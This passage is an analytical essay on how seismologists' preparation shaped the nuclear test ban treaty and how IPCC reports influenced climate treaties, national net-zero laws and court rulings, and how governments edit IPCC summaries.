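There is good evidence that the group's preparation was not enough by itself to produce a treaty. The group published its first two reports in 1978 and 1979, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a full ban, but those talks ended in 1980 without a treaty. The group had only a design on paper then, but seismology had little to do with the later delay either. The important changes between 1980 and 1994 were the end of the Cold War and the decisions by Russia, France and the United States to stop testing.

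Many of the difficult questions in the negotiations of 1994 to 1996 were also ones that seismologists could not answer. Some nuclear powers wanted to keep the right to conduct very small tests, and China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions. In 1995 the United States and France accepted a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, although no network can detect the smallest. The United States had refused a full ban in 1963 without enough inspections to check a few dozen doubtful earthquakes, so it had evidently changed its mind about how much certainty it needed.

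The other three networks also weaken the case that the preparation mattered. Negotiators agreed on them in the same two and a half years, although none had a comparable twenty-year history. However, these networks copied much of the seismic network's structure, which shortened the work.

The strongest argument that the group's work mattered is that the opportunity for a treaty passed quickly. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and the US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999. If the negotiators had started designing a seismic network in 1994, they might have needed several more years, since the trial that began in 1995 ran for five. Inspections, which the group had not been asked to design, held up the talks until the end, which also suggests that its preparation saved time elsewhere. Governments wanted a treaty in the 1990s for political reasons, but the seismologists' preparation probably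 helps explain why they finished one in time. Records of how many negotiating sessions each part of the verification system took would test this better than the participants' recollections.

The talks nearly failed anyway. The conference worked by consensus, and India refused to join. According to *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors who oppose nuclear weapons, the talks ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. The negotiators adopted that condition to get the treaty agreed, and it has kept the treaty out of force.

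### The Senate vote and the National Academies reviews

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997. Republican leaders held no vote on it for two years, then scheduled one at short notice. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, short of the 67 votes it needed.

Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that American warheads might become unreliable without testing. Shortly before the vote, the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America had issued a joint statement that the completed network could meet its goal of detecting explosions of about 1 kiloton. This expert consensus on seismology did not really contradict the opponents, who were worried about smaller explosions. The reliability of the warheads was outside seismologists' expertise, and the directors of the American weapons laboratories testified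 that they could not guarantee the warheads indefinitely without tests.

In 2002 a National Academies committee addressed both objections. It concluded that the United States had the technical ability to keep its warheads safe and reliable without testing if it paid for the work. It also found that no country could be confident of hiding a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons, even a muffled one. A second committee reported in 2012 that monitoring had improved further.

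The 2012 committee left open the possibility that some tests would go unnoticed. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the committee found that muffling a test in a salt cavern had cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70 at most, and that in harder rock the factor would be 20 to 40. A 1-kiloton explosion in a rock cavity might therefore look like one of 25 to 50 tons. The committee thought that tests below 100 tons could help a country check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield ones, and that tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could improve some designs. Senators could accept these findings and still disagree about whether the risk of undetected tests was too high or was trivial compared with the risk of new tests by everyone else.

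Some people changed their minds as the evidence improved. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state during the ozone talks, said in 2009 that Republicans might have been right to reject the treaty ten years earlier but would be right to approve it now. But both reviews arrived when the Senate had no vote planned, and governments sidelined them because the decision they were meant to inform never came up. George W. Bush opposed the treaty. Barack Obama promised to pursue ratification, but he never found 67 votes and did not ask the Senate to try again.

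### Testing threats and an accusation

By 2026 the treaty had 188 signatories, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) put ratifications at 179, after Tonga's that summer. The treaty still lacks ratification from nine of the 44 named states, including the United States, China, India, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Countries have carried out fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the five decades before. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Twenty stations picked up the first and smallest, when the network was only 60 per cent complete.

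On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy does the testing, and that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions. Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

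On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had muffled the explosion. He added that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. The United States had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the treaty. China called the claim groundless and a pretext for American tests.

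The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the monitoring network while the treaty waits to enter into force. On the day of the accusation, CTBTO (2026) said it had found no event consistent with a test on the alleged date. Eleven days later it added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tons, the size the network can identify with confidence, so the data alone could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible, because the network can detect events that are too weak to identify.

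Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the event's magnitude at 2.75 and said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of at least 4.9, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), an American earthquake-preparedness group. Even the weakest therefore moved the ground about 140 times as much as this event.

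Ben Dando, a seismologist at the Norwegian institute that helped build the network, was more cautious in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) and could neither confirm nor rule out a test. An explosion sends out strong compressional waves and weak shear waves, and the 2020 signal fitted that pattern. But an earthquake can look the same from some directions, and only one station, about 450 miles away in Kazakhstan, had a usable record. Dando estimated that an ordinary explosion of that magnitude would yield tens of tons, and that a muffled one could yield hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

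Dando's range is consistent with the American claim, but that claim is very hard to disprove because almost any faint signal near a test site could come from a larger, muffled explosion. American officials may have other evidence, but Yeaw declined to say whether they did. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute, found nothing in the images that settled the matter.

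If the treaty were in force, a member state could ask for an on-site inspection to test the accusation. It is not in force partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The United States has looked for other ways to reduce the uncertainty. On 30 September 2026, the US nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to help its scientists recognise muffled nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites. Daryl Kimball argued for similar measures at former test sites that month in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Such visits could make future suspicious signals easier to explain, but they would probably come too late to settle what happened in June 2020.

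## What IPCC reports changed in the climate treaties

The seismologists worked for almost twenty years before governments opened talks that could use their design. Climate negotiators, by contrast, have met almost every year since 1995, so some treaty decision is usually due soon after a major IPCC report. The timing of a decision is therefore weak evidence of the report's influence, because a decision would have followed whatever the scientists had found. Figures and ideas that governments copied from a report and could not easily have got elsewhere are better evidence.

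### The 1990 and 1995 reports

The IPCC's first report, which governments approved in August 1990, stated with certainty that human emissions were strengthening the natural greenhouse effect. The IPCC thought it would take a decade or more to detect the resulting warming beyond doubt. It also calculated that holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60 per cent. That December the UN General Assembly opened talks on a convention, and governments finished it in May 1992. According to Climate Analytics' *Battle lines drawn at IPCC plenary as timeline decision successfully delayed* (2025), the 1990 report helped to start the process. Climate Analytics is a research institute that campaigns for strict limits on warming, but the dates support its claim.

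The convention's commitments fell far short of the calculation. Governments adopted the goal of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations, but rich countries promised only to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. The sociologist Robert Brulle told The Intercept (2022) that the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby, supported the convention "because it was toothless". The report seems to have helped put climate on the agenda, but the United States, which opposed binding targets, largely determined how much countries had to do.

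The IPCC's Second Assessment Report, which governments accepted in December 1995, concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Governments had agreed in Berlin eight months earlier to negotiate binding cuts for rich countries, so this conclusion cannot have caused the Kyoto talks. It may have helped the talks progress in July 1996, when the United States first said it would accept a binding target and ministers endorsed the report in a declaration. Several governments, including oil exporters, objected, so the conference took note of the declaration without adopting it.

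The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut their combined emissions by about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008 to 2012. That target did not come from any IPCC scenario, and the United States never ratified the treaty. The IPCC's clearest contribution was to the accounting. Kyoto covers several gases, and negotiators used the IPCC's global warming potentials to add them up, much as the Montreal Protocol uses ozone-depleting potentials. A gas's global warming potential is the warming effect of one tonne over a chosen period, divided by that of one tonne of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's 1995 report gave methane a potential of 21 over 100 years, so a country that emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane counted as emitting the equivalent of 142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

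Governments chose the 100-year period. Over 20 years, methane's global warming potential was 56, so the same country would have counted as emitting 212 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, more than half of it from methane. As with ozone, scientists supplied the weights, but the political choice of period determined how much emissions from cattle and gas leaks counted relative to those from coal.

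The third report is a useful test of the IPCC's influence because the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol just as the evidence got stronger. In January 2001 IPCC scientists reported that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was probably due to greenhouse gases. In March President George W. Bush rejected the treaty, citing its cost, the exemption for developing countries and the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". He then asked the US National Academies to check the IPCC's conclusions. In June they broadly agreed with the IPCC, but he did not change his mind.

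### Bali, the 2°C limit and Paris

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007, called warming "unequivocal" and found it very likely that people had caused most of it since the mid-twentieth century. It also suggested that rich countries would have to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020 to hold greenhouse gases at a low concentration. When governments met in Bali that December to plan a successor to Kyoto, the European Union wanted those figures in the main decision, and the United States refused. Governments settled on the phrase "deep cuts" and a footnote citing pages of the IPCC report. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the 25 to 40 per cent range, and on governments' references to it at Bali and later conferences, when it upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent by 2020.

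Governments, not the IPCC, chose the 2°C limit, and the IPCC's rules would not have let it recommend one. The European Union had backed the figure since 1996, and governments adopted it in Cancún in 2010, promising to review whether it was strict enough. Between 2013 and 2015, about 70 experts, many of them IPCC authors, answered delegates' questions in the convention's structured expert dialogue. The dialogue's final report, in May 2015, advised against treating 2°C as a safe level. It described the limit as a line to defend, with less warming preferable, but acknowledged that there was less research on 1.5°C.

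Seven months later, in the Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. According to *From Targets to Action*, the mention of 1.5°C surprised many, because experts were still arguing about whether even 2°C was feasible. Small island states had already been asking for it for years. The dialogue gave them an official document to quote, which probably helped their case. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that the 2013 and 2014 IPCC reports "have been credited" with informing the Paris goal, but its link for that claim leads back to Climate Analytics.

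Those reports had a clearer effect on Article 4 of the agreement. They showed that warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, so warming stops only if emissions reach net zero, meaning that people remove as much from the air as they still emit. In Article 4, governments set the aim of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century, which Kyoto had not included.

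### The 2018 report on 1.5°C

In Paris, governments also asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C. Meyer (2018) writes in *Science Group Deeply Alarmed by Efforts to Downplay IPCC Special Report* that they wanted to know how to close the gap between their pledges and their goals. They had therefore adopted the 1.5°C goal three years before they learned what meeting it would take.

*Global Warming of 1.5°C*, published by the IPCC in October 2018, found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050 to keep warming to 1.5°C. To keep it to 2°C, emissions would have to fall by about 25 per cent over the same period and reach net zero around 2070.

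A rough calculation comes close to those dates. At the start of 2018 people were emitting about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If emissions fall to zero in a straight line, they average half that, or about 21 billion tonnes a year. Dividing the remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit and stay under the limit, by 21 billion tonnes gives the number of years left to reach zero.

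| Limit | Chance of staying below it | Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | Years to zero | Straight-line date | Date in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | One in two | 580 | 28 | 2045 | Around 2050 |
| 2°C | Two in three | 1,170 | 56 | 2073 | Around 2070 |

In the 1.5°C scenarios emissions fall faster at first, which leaves room for a slightly later finish.

A government can't easily write a global temperature limit into national law, since no country controls the temperature alone. It can legislate a date for reaching net-zero emissions, and the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming found that global CO2 emissions would need to reach net zero around 2050 to stay within that limit.

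### "Welcome" or "note"

Two months after the report, governments met in Katowice, Poland, to write the rules for the Paris Agreement. On 8 December the conference's science advisory body considered a draft that "noted" the report and welcomed only "the efforts" of its authors. Noting is among the weakest forms of acknowledgement in a UN text. REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018) prints a transcript of the session.

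The Maldives, speaking for the small island states, asked the meeting to welcome the report itself. The least developed countries and many other governments agreed, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait did not. The American delegate said that accepting the report at the IPCC in October "does not imply endorsement of the specific findings". Russia thought it was enough to welcome the authors' work. The Saudi delegate made only a procedural complaint, that the islands had offered a counter-proposal without formally objecting to the draft. St Kitts and Nevis then objected formally and called it "ludicrous" that governments could not welcome a report they had requested.

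The delegates argued for more than an hour. The chair then suggested dropping the sentence that noted the report and welcoming only its authors' efforts. The European Union, the Latin American group, the Maldives and Ethiopia refused. Without consensus, the matter passed automatically to the next session, in June 2019. Ayman Shasly, who negotiates for Saudi Arabia at both the IPCC and the climate talks, told the climate news site Carbon Brief that the island states should have objected earlier, in the negotiating rooms. He may have been right about the etiquette, but that does not explain why four large oil producers preferred the weaker verb, "note".

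A week later the full conference welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited governments to use it, so governments could praise its delivery without accepting its findings. The report was clearly politicized, since governments were fighting over its standing. Researchers at Aberystwyth University (2024) see struggles over IPCC reports as a sign of the reports' impact on the talks. These struggles are good evidence that governments expect the reports to matter, though governments can be wrong about that. REDD-Monitor thought the dispute mattered very little, because nobody in Katowice was discussing whether to leave fossil fuels in the ground.

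### Net-zero laws

The effect of the 2018 report on policy is unusually well documented in Britain. A week after it came out, ministers asked their statutory advisers, the Climate Change Committee, whether to tighten the country's target of an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050. The committee recommended net zero in May 2019, and Parliament changed the law in June. The committee had also found that net zero would cost 1 to 2 per cent of national income a year by 2050, the same cost Parliament had accepted in 2008 for the 80 per cent cut. The report led ministers to ask for the advice, but cheaper technology goes a long way to explaining why they welcomed it.

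New Zealand copied its methane target directly from an IPCC report. Its 2019 law requires farmers and other sources to cut methane from livestock and waste by 24 to 47 per cent by 2050, the range for agricultural methane in the report's 1.5°C scenarios. That range is global, and farming produces about half of New Zealand's emissions, so officials starting from local costs would be very unlikely to have chosen the same two numbers. In October 2025 a later government, under pressure from farmers, announced that it would lower the target to between 14 and 24 per cent.

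Other countries' dates also suggest copying. *The impact of statutory net-zero targets on clean energy investment* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 countries with net-zero targets, 14 of which have put them into law. Eleven of the 14 laws aim for 2050, although countries such as Norway, Japan and Australia face very different costs. The report's global date probably helped countries settle on the same year. But five of the eleven belong to the European Union, which coordinates its members' targets, and 2050 is also an attractive round number.

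Some governments acted before the 2018 report. Sweden passed a law in 2017 to reach net zero by 2045, and the Paris Agreement already included the goal of balancing emissions and removals. *Decarbonization at What Cost?* found that countries' first net-zero declarations were concentrated in 2020 and 2021. That timing fits a delayed response to the 2018 report, but governments were also due to submit new pledges before the 2021 Glasgow conference.

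Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the laws changed investment by comparing listed companies' spending on low-carbon and fossil-fuel power before and after each law, using data from 2014 to 2023. Where the law set a date of 2045 or earlier, low-carbon spending roughly doubled, but only Germany, Austria and Finland have such dates, and three countries are too few to give much confidence in the size of the effect. Across all the countries with dates up to 2050, they found no significant average effect. So even if the report did prompt the rush to 2050, laws with that date seem to have done little for investment by themselves.

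### Glasgow and the first global stocktake

The first part of the IPCC's sixth assessment appeared in August 2021, three months before the Glasgow conference. In *Climate science as foundation for global climate negotiations*, Forster, Pirani and colleagues (2023) traced passages of the Glasgow Climate Pact to IPCC findings. In the pact, governments welcomed the new report and recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting carbon dioxide by 45 per cent by 2030 and to net zero "around mid-century". These figures came from the 2018 report, and the four governments that had refused to welcome that report in Katowice now accepted them.

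The tracing is convincing on where the words came from but weaker on why governments agreed to them. The team also had an interest in the answer, since it included IPCC scientists and an official from the British government unit that ran the conference. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that science might not have been so prominent without the British presidency and public pressure. The United States accepted in 2021 what it had resisted in 2018, and Joe Biden's election in place of Donald Trump explains that shift better than new evidence does.

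In Dubai in December 2023, governments completed the first global stocktake, the five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. They took up the sixth assessment's finding that greenhouse gas emissions must fall by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, compared with 2019. They also called on countries to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030 and to move away from fossil fuels, which no climate conference had done before. Climate Analytics credits the IPCC with preparing the way for these energy commitments, but the IPCC contributed less directly to them than to the emissions figures, because the tripling goal came from international energy agencies.

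### Citations, courts and members of parliament

Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2022), in *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*, tried to measure the influence of climate research with a database that links policy documents to the research they cite. They found 10,846 documents on climate change among about 800,000, and the number of these documents peaked around major diplomatic decisions. However, they counted citations of research papers, not of IPCC reports. The IPCC appears in the data as a publisher of policy documents, and it cited 54,251 papers, more than any other publisher. The counts also do not show whether a document accepted the research it cited. The Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, cited 12,914 papers, more than twice as many as the World Health Organization.

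*Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025) found that 97 of the 258 climate modellers with the most policy influence had been IPCC authors. In a matched sample, policy documents cited half of the influential scientists' papers, compared with 28 per cent of other scientists' papers on nearly identical subjects. This suggests that reputation helps research reach officials. Governments and the IPCC's bureau tend to pick scientists who already have a reputation, so the findings don't show that the IPCC creates it.

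Court rulings are better evidence because a judge can order a government to act and must give reasons. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the state to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. The government had been on course for a cut of 17 per cent at most. The 25 per cent was the bottom of the range that the Bali footnote referred to, and the judges stressed that governments had repeatedly cited that range.

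The German case depended on the 2018 report. Government advisers took one of its global carbon budgets and gave Germany a share in proportion to its population, which came to 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. Existing law would have let the country use nearly all of this by 2030. In April 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that this left too much of the burden to people living after 2030. The court's reasoning relied on the budget, although dividing it by population was a moral choice that the IPCC had not made. Within two months parliament moved the net-zero date from 2050 to 2045, with an election due that September. Germany is also one of the three countries where Zhou and colleagues found an effect on investment.

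*Science in the courtroom* (Walker-Crawford, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) analysed the public documents of 17 climate lawsuits and found that courts generally rank IPCC reports above other scientific evidence. The parties rarely dispute the findings but argue over what they imply. Judges in Europe often emphasise that governments agreed the reports, while American judges emphasise peer review. So when governments approve a summary line by line, they also make it harder to disown in court. The team chose high-profile cases, so the study cannot show how often IPCC evidence decides the outcome.

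A court ruling also answers REDD-Monitor's doubts about Katowice. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, whose judges had met IPCC scientists beforehand, treated 1.5°C as the primary goal that governments had agreed under the Paris Agreement. It relied on the wording of their decisions at conferences such as Glasgow and Dubai, so the verbs governments choose at a conference can carry legal weight.

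Ordinary legislators seem to absorb much less of the IPCC's reports. Kenny and Geese (2025), in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, surveyed 100 British MPs in autumn 2023 about one of the IPCC's most publicised findings, that global emissions had to peak by 2025 to keep 1.5°C within reach. Just under 15 per cent chose the right year from six options, slightly fewer than would be expected from guessing. The survey excluded ministers and covered only one finding. Even so, the reports probably influence governments more through advisers, negotiators and courts than by informing politicians in general.

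### Separating the reports from the price of solar panels

People who say that IPCC reports set states' goals and people who say that emissions followed costs and domestic politics are often talking about different things. The island states and the European Union did more than the IPCC to choose the temperature limits, but the dates and percentages that governments attached to those limits come largely from IPCC reports. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990, and the critics quoted in *Tired of climate targets?* point out that governments have yet to adopt consistent national policies to meet past targets.

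The warming outlook has still improved. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 climate conference, states that some projections before the Paris Agreement exceeded 4°C of warming, and that full implementation of national plans would now lead to about 2.6°C. The draft also notes the large fall in the cost of renewable energy, but does not estimate how much this contributed to the improvement. Governments did not adopt the draft. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final version, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels.

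Solar power became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and the early 2020s, so even governments that ignored IPCC reports would have built more of it. A researcher who compared policies before and after a report and subtracted the effect of prices would also remove some of the influence they were trying to measure. Solar panels became cheap partly because Germany and later China subsidised them when they were expensive, and concern about climate change was one of Germany's reasons.

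Comparing sectors would better show whether the 2018 report or falling prices led governments to tighten their policies. Cheap solar panels help a government clean up its electricity supply, but do much less to cut emissions from cement, aviation or cattle. If the report influenced governments, their policies should have tightened in those sectors too afterward. If prices were the main cause, nearly all the change should be in electricity. New Zealand's methane target is a small example of both influences, because one government adopted it without any cheap technology for meeting it, and a later one weakened it when the cost became clear.

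Researchers could also rank countries by how cheap wind and solar power were there in 2018 and see whether the rank predicts which countries adopted net-zero laws, and when. If it doesn't, prices probably did not drive the laws. Cabinet papers would help with individual countries, especially those that show what ministers planned before October 2018.

Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments have put off until March 2027 a decision on whether all the next IPCC reports will appear in time for the second global stocktake, in 2028. If some reports miss it, researchers could compare its text with that of the 2023 stocktake to see whether governments still include percentages and dates, and whose figures they use. This would be an imperfect test of the reports' influence, because the governments that delay the reports may be the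 same ones that resist the targets.

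## Government control of the IPCC's wording and timetable

Before governments quote an IPCC figure in a treaty decision, their delegates have usually had a chance to argue over the sentence it came from. Governments also decide what each report covers, when it appears and how much money the panel may spend. This control can commit them to the findings or let them suppress inconvenient ones, depending on what governments and authors can each refuse.

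### How a summary gets written

Governments agree on a report's outline, then they and accredited observer organisations nominate authors. The bureau, the panel's elected scientific leadership, chooses from the nominees. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone review the third. For the 2021 report on physical science, the authors had to address about 78,000 comments.

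Delegates then meet the authors for a week or more to approve the summary for policymakers. A co-chair puts the text on a screen and goes through it sentence by sentence, and each sentence stands unless someone objects. The authors respond to objections by explaining the evidence or offering another wording, and delegates take the hard cases to smaller groups, often late at night.

The authors can refuse any wording in the summary that contradicts the chapters, but a government can object to any wording it dislikes. If a chapter concludes that people very likely caused most of the recent warming, a delegate who wants the summary to blame natural cycles will fail, because the authors will point to the chapter. But the delegate can keep objecting to the sentence about human causes until the meeting shortens it, moves it to a footnote or drops it. Governments can therefore weaken a summary much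 more easily by leaving findings out than by adding false ones.

Governments have less power over the chapters than over the summary, because they "accept" the chapters as a whole without debating each line. After the meeting, authors edit any passages in the chapters that no longer match the approved summary, and the IPCC publishes a list of these edits.

Under the IPCC's rules, no government has a veto. Members should use their best endeavours to reach consensus. If they fail to agree on a report, those who disagree can have their views recorded. If they fail to agree on procedure, the World Meteorological Organization's regulations apply, which provide for votes. In practice, the panel votes to elect its leaders and seeks consensus on nearly everything else.

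### The 1995 detection chapter

The climate scientist Ben Santer was lead author of the 1995 science report's eighth chapter, which assessed whether researchers could yet detect a human effect on the climate. When governments met in Madrid that November to approve the report's summary, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait argued that the evidence was too uncertain to support the conclusion the authors wanted. Some delegates thought "appreciable" human influence was too strong. The meeting settled on the weaker "discernible", reportedly at the suggestion of the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, and both the authors and the oil exporters accepted the finding in that form.

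Santer then revised the chapter, partly to answer comments from governments. Before the Madrid meeting, the US State Department had asked that authors keep their chapters open until after the discussion there. Santer removed a closing summary, which the other chapters did not have, and several cautious sentences, including one saying that none of the studies cited gave clear evidence for attributing the observed changes to greenhouse gases.

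In a June 1996 *Wall Street Journal* article, Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who had taken no part in the report, accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review. Santer and about 40 colleagues replied that they had followed the rules and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. *Self-Governance and Peer Review in Science-for-Policy* (Edwards and Schneider, 2001) later found no breach of the rules, though the rules at the time were vague about how authors should finish a chapter after a plenary.

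Seitz was right that the text changed after the meeting but wrong about what that implied, because the governments that had pushed hardest in Madrid wanted a weaker conclusion. Still, people who had not been there could see only that officials had met and that caveats had then disappeared. The design view predicts this loss of credibility when governments help to write science.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

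The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake was in a passage that governments had not approved line by line. A chapter of its 2007 report on impacts put the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high". The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Large glaciers cannot melt that fast. Reviewers had queried the passage, but the authors did not follow up properly. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010.

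The claim never reached the summary for policymakers. The delegates probably deserve little credit for that, but the episode does show that the weak point was expert review of a chapter dozens of pages long, rather than line-by-line approval.

The UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. Its committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall. It wanted review editors to make sure that authors dealt with reviewers' comments, and clearer rules for sources that had not been peer-reviewed. It criticised the impacts report for attaching high confidence to vague statements. The committee supported keeping line-by-line approval of the summaries but proposed that governments send written comments beforehand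 to shorten the approval meeting. In 2011 the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors and an executive committee to run the panel between sessions.

### The country groups that disappeared in 2014

Governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary on mitigation (ways of cutting emissions). The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and charted the growth in each group's emissions. The 1992 climate convention divides countries differently, requiring only those on its list of developed states to take the lead. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and South Korea are not on that list, but the World Bank classed all three as high-income. China had recently become an upper-middle-income country, and emissions in that group had risen fastest.

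The talks that led to the Paris Agreement were under way, and one of the main disputes was whether to keep the 1992 climate convention's division between developed and developing countries. Charts that grouped countries by income would have given one side official support. Several developing countries objected, and delegates removed the charts and the text about them from the summary for policymakers. Both stayed in the technical summary and the chapters.

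The text on international cooperation fared worse. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped to lead that chapter, wrote in an open letter to the IPCC's leaders that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of it. He thought the Summary for Policymakers might be better called a summary "by" policymakers. Governments were reluctant to approve even a neutral description of a treaty while they were negotiating the next one.

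IPCC authors disagreed about the country groups. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi (2014), in *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries*, regretted losing information that policymakers needed. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political Implications of Data Presentation*, answered that no way of grouping countries is neutral, and that showing the emissions in several ways might have avoided the fight. That seems right for the charts, but it is harder to apply to Stavins's section, which lost most of its text regardless of how the data were presented.

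*A multistage crucible of revision and approval* (Mach, Freeman et al., 2016) compares successive versions of several summaries. Government review and approval usually made them longer, by 17 to 53 per cent. Summaries shrank only where the subject was politically sensitive and delegates could not agree. In the one summary tracked through every stage, authors made most of the revisions before the plenary opened, in response to written comments. The Berlin cuts were therefore unusual, but they affected the passages that mattered most to the negotiations.

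### Does the process understate the risk?

Several researchers think the IPCC's findings tend to be too reassuring. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared past projections with what happened and found that scientists had underestimated change more often than they overestimated it. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

*Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that satellites had measured sea level rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, against an IPCC best estimate of 2.0. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It mentioned that this range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, which scientists could not yet model. The top of the range in the 2013 report was 82 centimetres, so a reader who took 59 as the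 worst case in 2007 would have seriously underestimated the possible rise.

*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn et al., 2022) searched the reports for mentions of each level of warming and found that warming above 2°C got less attention than its likelihood warranted. Governments may have contributed to this by asking for a special report on 1.5°C, but no government has asked for one on 4°C.

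The IPCC has sometimes overstated warming or its effects. In 1990 it expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions kept growing, and the world has warmed by about 0.2°C per decade since. Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, traced most of that gap to greenhouse gases growing more slowly than the IPCC had assumed. The IPCC's 2007 claim that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 also exaggerated the danger.

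This evidence also does little to implicate governments. Brysse and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to scientists, who fear being called alarmist more than they fear being too cautious. The authors, rather than the delegates, left the ice sheets out. Delegates have weakened findings directly in a few cases. In Brussels in 2007, China and Saudi Arabia objected to a statement of "very high confidence" that climate change was affecting natural systems. Delegates kept the statement but dropped the confidence level, and some authors protested. A systematic test would compare the authors' final draft with the approved text and count how many findings became weaker and how many became stronger. Until somebody does that for several reports, the best guess is that scientific caution accounts for most of the understatement and government approval for a smaller part, concentrated in the sentences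 about who should act.

### Three reports and one deadline

The seventh assessment began in July 2023. As before, it will have three main reports, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation, followed by a synthesis due by late 2029. According to *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026), governments routinely followed the advice of the scientists in charge on timing in earlier assessments. This time the advice is to publish all three main reports in 2028, but governments failed to agree on a schedule in Istanbul in January 2024, then in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and, in October 2026, Addis Ababa.

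Timing is difficult partly because an IPCC assessment takes about seven years and the global stocktake comes every five. In 2017 the IPCC considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with updates, or keeping seven and writing special reports for the stocktake. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that the group in charge of the question ended in deadlock. The first stocktake could use the sixth assessment, which had finished months earlier. The second is due to conclude at the UN climate conference in late 2028.

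Delegates in Addis Ababa reduced seven proposals to four.

| Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Reports ready for the 2028 conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |
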